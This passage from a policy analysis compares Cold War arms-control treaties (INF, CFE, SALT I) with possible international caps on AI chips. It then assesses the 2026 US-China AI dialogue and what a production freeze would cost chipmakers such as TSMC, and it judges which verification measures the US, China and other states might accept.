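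The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. According to Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019), the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this, and had complained for years that the treaty barred it from having weapons that neighbors such as China could build. The United States blamed the Russian violation when it withdrew in August 2019, though President Trump had also cited China's missiles. A chip agreement between two states could come under similar pressure if a third state built up its stock of chips.

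### Conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 countries signed in November 1990, set equal ceilings for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The Eastern bloc led in almost every category. Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years* gives these figures:

| Weapon | NATO held | Eastern bloc held | Ceiling for each side | NATO's cut | Eastern bloc's cut |
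|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 25,091 | 33,191 | 20,000 | 5,949 | 13,191 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 34,453 | 42,949 | 30,000 | 4,631 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,620 | 26,953 | 20,000 | 2,334 | 6,953 |
| Aircraft | 5,939 | 8,372 | 6,800 | 0 | 1,572 |
| Helicopters | 1,736 | 1,701 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

NATO cut slightly more than the ceilings required, and most of the weapons it gave up had belonged to East Germany, which had just united with West Germany. Excluding those weapons, NATO had to destroy about 3,700, or 6 percent of its total, while the Eastern bloc destroyed more than 30 percent. These estimates come from a Congressional Budget Office memorandum printed with the chief American negotiator's speech, *Statement of Ambassador R. James Woolsey*.

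In return, the Soviet Union got a ceiling on NATO's forces and the right to inspect its bases. These were small gains for such a large cut, but the Soviet lead was already disappearing. The memorandum estimates that in 1988 the Warsaw Pact's ground forces in central Europe were about 1.5 times as strong as NATO's. After Soviet and East European cuts in 1989, the ratio was 1.2 to 1. The Pact then fell apart, and Soviet forces alone were about as strong as NATO's. With the treaty in full effect, NATO would be ahead by 1.7 to 1. *CFE Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, says such an outcome would have been "inconceivable" if the Cold War had not been nearly over.

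The treaty therefore supports the argument for trading a lead before it shrinks, but also suggests that leading states may not do so until much of the lead has gone. The Soviet Union might have won more concessions in exchange for cutting its tanks in 1985. State A would be delaying in the same way if it waited until State B had 4.9 million chips and could break out too.

The Soviet Union also kept a good deal of its surplus out of the treaty. Before the signing, it moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. That was far more than the whole Eastern bloc had to destroy. It claimed that the treaty did not cover some of its remaining forces, such as naval infantry. The dispute delayed ratification until the Soviet Union promised in June 1991 to destroy at least 14,500 of the pieces it had moved. NATO could inspect all the destruction in Europe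 but had to rely on satellites east of the Urals. State A could similarly ship chips to a country outside the agreement before the count began.

Russia stopped taking part in the treaty in 2007, boycotted its consultative group from 2015 and formally withdrew in November 2023, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). By then it was fighting a full-scale war against Ukraine, another party to the treaty. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, Sullivan (2023) announced that the United States would suspend its own obligations a month later. The equal ceilings had held for about 17 years, until Russia lost interest in them.

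### SALT I and the Senate

When the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in 1972, each side led in different weapons. The Soviet Union had increased its land-based intercontinental missiles from about 1,000 to 1,500 during the talks, while the United States had stayed at 1,054 since 1967. But the United States had more long-range bombers, and it had more warheads because it was fitting several to each missile, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains.

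The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build more land-based missile launchers, which preserved the Soviet lead. It also capped missile launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. In return for accepting lower limits, the United States halted a Soviet buildup of about 200 land-based missiles a year. It gave up little, since it was not adding launchers itself and the agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. Supporters argued that the agreement was better than none and would lead to more favorable ones, according to testimony republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022).

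This offset one kind of advantage with another, and the parties could not agree on how much each was worth. The Soviet delegation said the Soviet Union's extra submarines only partly made up for allied submarines and American submarine bases overseas. The American delegation rejected that reasoning.

The US Senate was unhappy too. Congress's resolution approving the agreement, *Public Law 92-448* (1972), endorsed a "principle of equality" that Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had declared in Moscow. Senator Henry Jackson added an amendment that asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces below Soviet levels. *The Aftermath of SALT*, an article from the time, judged that the Senate had enough votes to block a permanent agreement on similar terms. A minority could do this because a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators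 voting.

The interim agreement was to last five years, and both governments said they would keep observing it after it expired in 1977. Equal numbers of missiles and bombers became a principal American aim in the next round, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The resulting treaty was based on "equality and equal security", according to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The Senate never approved it, and the United States abandoned its limits in 1986.

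Senators could easily count launchers, but the value of better bombers was harder to explain to voters. A president who accepted a lower chip ceiling in return for inspections would have the same problem. The INF and CFE treaties required much more unequal cuts than SALT I, but both sides ended with the same limit, which was zero for the INF missiles. A common ceiling on chips would have the same political advantage. If State B took 120 days to stop, however, that ceiling would have to be about 2.4 million chips instead of 4.9 million. State A would have to give up another 2.5 million chips, worth about $76 billion, to make the limits equal.

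## Where governments stand

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a cap on AI chips that would bind both countries, and no such cap appears in public accounts of their 2026 talks. The two governments have discussed how to warn each other about dangerous incidents and how to test AI models before release. The United States limits only the chips that China can buy.

### The September agreement

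President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, where their governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Officials held a first exchange on AI during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). They also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

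The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks are mainly about AI smarter than humans. The official texts differ slightly on timing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November 2026".

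Neither government has explained how the incident channel will work. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites the writer Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

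A good channel could slightly speed up the response to a breakout. In the earlier breakdown of the 60-day response, other states needed 15 days to confirm what a change at a data center meant. If a direct line cut that to five days, State A's margin would rise from −31 days to −21. But a government that was breaking out would have a strong reason to lie, so the channel would probably be more useful for accidents and false alarms.

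### November and the Shenzhen meeting

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. In early October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson suggested asking the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. By November 17, the governments had not announced a date.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But American officials told CNBC that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement, as Stan (2026) noted in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*. A November 24 column on the Chinese news site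 Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the dialogue took place. Officials may have met quietly, or the two sides may have postponed it.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account is vaguer. In it, Xi calls on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but the ministry describes no specific mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes. Even as Bessent describes it, the agreement would restrict only how armed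 forces use AI, and both countries could still train any system.

Chip limits were probably not on the November agenda. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on people close to the talks and listed three likely subjects: a shared scale for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in AI governance. A shared scale would still help in negotiating chip limits, because governments that cannot agree on which risks are serious are unlikely to agree on how many chips are dangerous.

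Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs may well take up most of the meeting, because their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### The American record

The Trump administration opposes international control of AI. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump took the same line in Shenzhen, where he rejected worldwide AI rules that might restrict the technology or hold it back. He had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

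The administration has loosened domestic rules too. In January 2025, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP but had not limited their size.

American policy on chips has moved further from parity since the H200 sales began. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. An administration with this view has no reason to reduce America's stock of chips while it can slow the growth of China's instead.

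### The Chinese record

China speaks much more favorably about international rules. In September, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. Neither statement commits China to limiting its computing capacity or admitting inspectors to its data centers.

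Beijing's actions suggest that it is very suspicious of hardware controls. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chip, a weaker model made for the Chinese market, contained features that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. NVIDIA denied that it did. Several proposed agreements depend on such features, though China might view the features differently if it held some of the keys.

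China's support for the United Nations also fits its interests, because China has a veto in the Security Council and a UN process would give a voice to many countries that resent American export controls. Beijing could therefore sincerely want global rules and still reject the inspections needed to enforce a chip cap.

### What a freeze would cost the chipmaking states

A production freeze would need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. None of them appears to have taken a public position on one.

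Taiwan would lose the most from a freeze. TSMC told investors in January 2025 that AI accelerators had brought in roughly 15 percent of its 2024 revenue of $90 billion, and that it expected this income to double in 2025. That implies about $27 billion, and a freeze in late 2026 would cost considerably more because the industry has kept growing. Taiwan might also fear for its security. Many Taiwanese believe that other countries would help defend the island partly because they need its chips, and a freeze would weaken that incentive.

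South Korea's losses would come mainly from high-bandwidth memory. At the end of 2024, high-bandwidth memory made up more than 40 percent of SK Hynix's revenue from DRAM, the standard type of working memory. SK Hynix and Samsung could offset part of the loss by switching some production lines to ordinary memory.

The freeze would affect the Netherlands mainly if it covered lithography machines. ASML sold about €8 billion of EUV machines in 2024, but some of them went to plants that make chips for phones and other products. Japan supplies materials and equipment to chip plants around the world. Its government has also spent heavily on Rapidus, a new company that aims to begin mass production of advanced chips in 2027. A ban on new plants could stop that project just before it started to pay off.

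Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have all restricted chip technology before, usually under American pressure. Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, and Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in 2025. South Korean companies have needed American permission to equip their plants in China. But these restrictions left companies in all four countries free to sell to American customers, who buy most AI chips, whereas a freeze would end those sales too.

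Recent agreements also point toward more production. In December 2025, Japan and South Korea signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing the AI supply chain. In November 2026, the United States signed an AI supply chain agreement with nine countries. Asked about that agreement, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" groups, as 曾 (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. The chipmaking states would probably consider a freeze only if Washington asked for it and somebody compensated them. Compensating TSMC for a year at the 2025 level would cost about a sixth of the $160 billion worth of chips State A would have to give up to bring its margin to zero.

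### Taiwan's status

Taiwan could not sign a chip treaty in the usual way. It is not a member of the United Nations, China claims it as a province, and most governments, including that of the United States, do not recognize it as a state. China would refuse to sign if Taiwan joined as a state, and Taiwan would refuse to comply if China signed on its behalf, because Beijing could then claim a right to send officials into Taiwanese factories. But a freeze that left Taiwan out would not cover the plants that make most of the world's AI processors.

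Nuclear inspectors have worked around Taiwan's disputed status for more than 50 years. The government in Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the United Nations. The next year, the United Nations gave the seat to Beijing, and the IAEA also recognized Beijing. Inspections in Taiwan continued under an agreement between the IAEA, Taiwan and the United States. The IAEA treats its relations with Taiwan as non-governmental and calls the island "Taiwan, China". When Beijing joined the treaty in 1992, it declared Taiwan's ratification illegal and void, but the inspections continued.

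A similar agreement could cover chip plants. The treaty's technical body, the United States and the authorities in Taiwan would sign it as a practical arrangement that took no position on who governs the island. Inspectors from other countries would visit the plants and report how many AI chips they made. China would get the information it needed, and Taiwan could keep Chinese officials out.

Beijing tolerated the nuclear inspections because it did not want Taiwan to have nuclear weapons, and it might similarly welcome limits on a company that supplies its main rival. However, the United States had unusual power over Taiwan's nuclear program because it supplied fuel and military protection. It made Taiwan stop secret weapons work in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist defected with evidence. It has less power over TSMC because American companies depend on TSMC's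 chips. Inspectors at TSMC would also see manufacturing methods that are worth far more to competitors than anything in a power reactor.

### Europe, India and the United Nations

Under its AI Act, the European Union already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission and assess those risks. This threshold is ten times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and passing it triggers extra duties instead of a ban. The act also exempts military and national security uses, so it is a much better precedent for inspecting companies than for inspecting governments.

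The EU also wants more chips. Its plans include up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip counted as one H100-equivalent, the five together would need about 586 days to complete the dangerous run in the example. European governments could therefore accept a common ceiling of 3 million chips and still have plenty of room to grow, but a production freeze would leave them permanently dependent on foreign companies.

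India is in a similar position with far less hardware. Its government has subsidized access to about 38,000 chips, which would need at least 21 years for the dangerous run even if all were as fast as an H100. India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considers the treaty's unequal terms discriminatory. It would probably object to a chip treaty that permanently gave two countries higher limits than everyone else. But under its 2008 nuclear agreement with the United States, India let the IAEA inspect its civilian reactors while keeping its military reactors closed. It might want the same division for data centers.

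On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. China's stated policy favors a UN process, but the US government had rejected global rules four days earlier. Other countries could agree on a framework without the United States, but it would not limit the country that owns most of the world's chips. Taiwan would also have no seat at the talks, so any rules on chip production would need a separate arrangement.

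### Which measures governments might accept

No government has been publicly asked to accept most of these measures, so the judgments below are inferences from related policies. They describe the positions of current governments, which could shift quickly after a serious AI disaster or a change of leadership.

| Measure | United States | China | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cap for the leader | Refuse | Probably accept if it can still grow | EU and India could accept a common ceiling |
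| Retiring or destroying chips | Refuse | Accept American cuts, resist its own | Little to lose |
| Production freeze | Refuse | Refuse if it covers Chinese plants | Chipmakers refuse without compensation |
| Monitored facilities | Refuse for now | Probably refuse intrusive checks | EU likely, India for civilian sites |
| Sharing company records | Possible in limited form | Reluctant | EU likely |
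| Third-country hosting | Accept only under American control | Accept for ordinary business | Depends on the host |
| Joint control | Refuse | Probably refuse | Unclear |

Lower caps have their clearest opponent in the American government, which treats its lead as a source of security and meant its November restrictions to protect that lead. China would gain the most from a lower American cap, but its decision to limit H200 imports suggests it also cares about making its own chips. It would probably reject any ceiling that stopped its factories from expanding.

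Washington is even less likely to destroy chips than to accept a cap, because some kinds of cap would still let companies rent out chips abroad. China has relatively few chips to spare, and nothing in its public statements suggests that it would scrap them. Both governments could start by retiring old chips that their owners were about to replace anyway, though this would barely change breakout times.

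More governments would oppose a production freeze than any other measure. The United States wants more data centers, China wants its own chip industry, the chipmaking states want to keep their sales, and Europe and India have barely started to build. Limits on the most advanced chipmaking equipment have better prospects because Japan and the Netherlands already enforce some against China. Asking them to extend those limits to the United States would be asking for much more.

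Inspection of data centers is unlikely soon, but more plausible than current rhetoric suggests. Both the United States and China let international inspectors visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, the US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, and both governments would probably insist on a similar exception for AI. They would also accept inspectors from an international body more readily than each other's.

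Company records may be the easiest place to start. American export licenses already require sellers and buyers to provide some of this information, and the EU can build on the AI Act. Neither the United States nor China has offered to share its companies' chip inventories with the other. They might begin by exchanging rough totals, which would reveal little about how the chips were being used. Their brief AI talks so far have been about incidents and testing, so even exchanging totals would go well beyond what either side has publicly agreed to discuss.

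American companies already host chips in the Gulf, and Chinese companies lease data centers abroad, so neither country objects to foreign hosting in principle. Each would object to its rival having the power to stop the chips. The November restrictions on overseas rentals show that Washington wants more control over foreign data centers, and it is very unlikely to give that control to China. Canada's insistence on digital sovereignty suggests that host countries might resist too.

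Joint control requires the most trust and has the least support. Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and Beijing takes the danger of a hidden off switch seriously enough to have questioned NVIDIA about it. The two governments could still test a small, neutral data center without either gaining power over the other's main chip stock. Such a pilot would fit their stated interest in comparing methods for testing models, but neither has proposed one.
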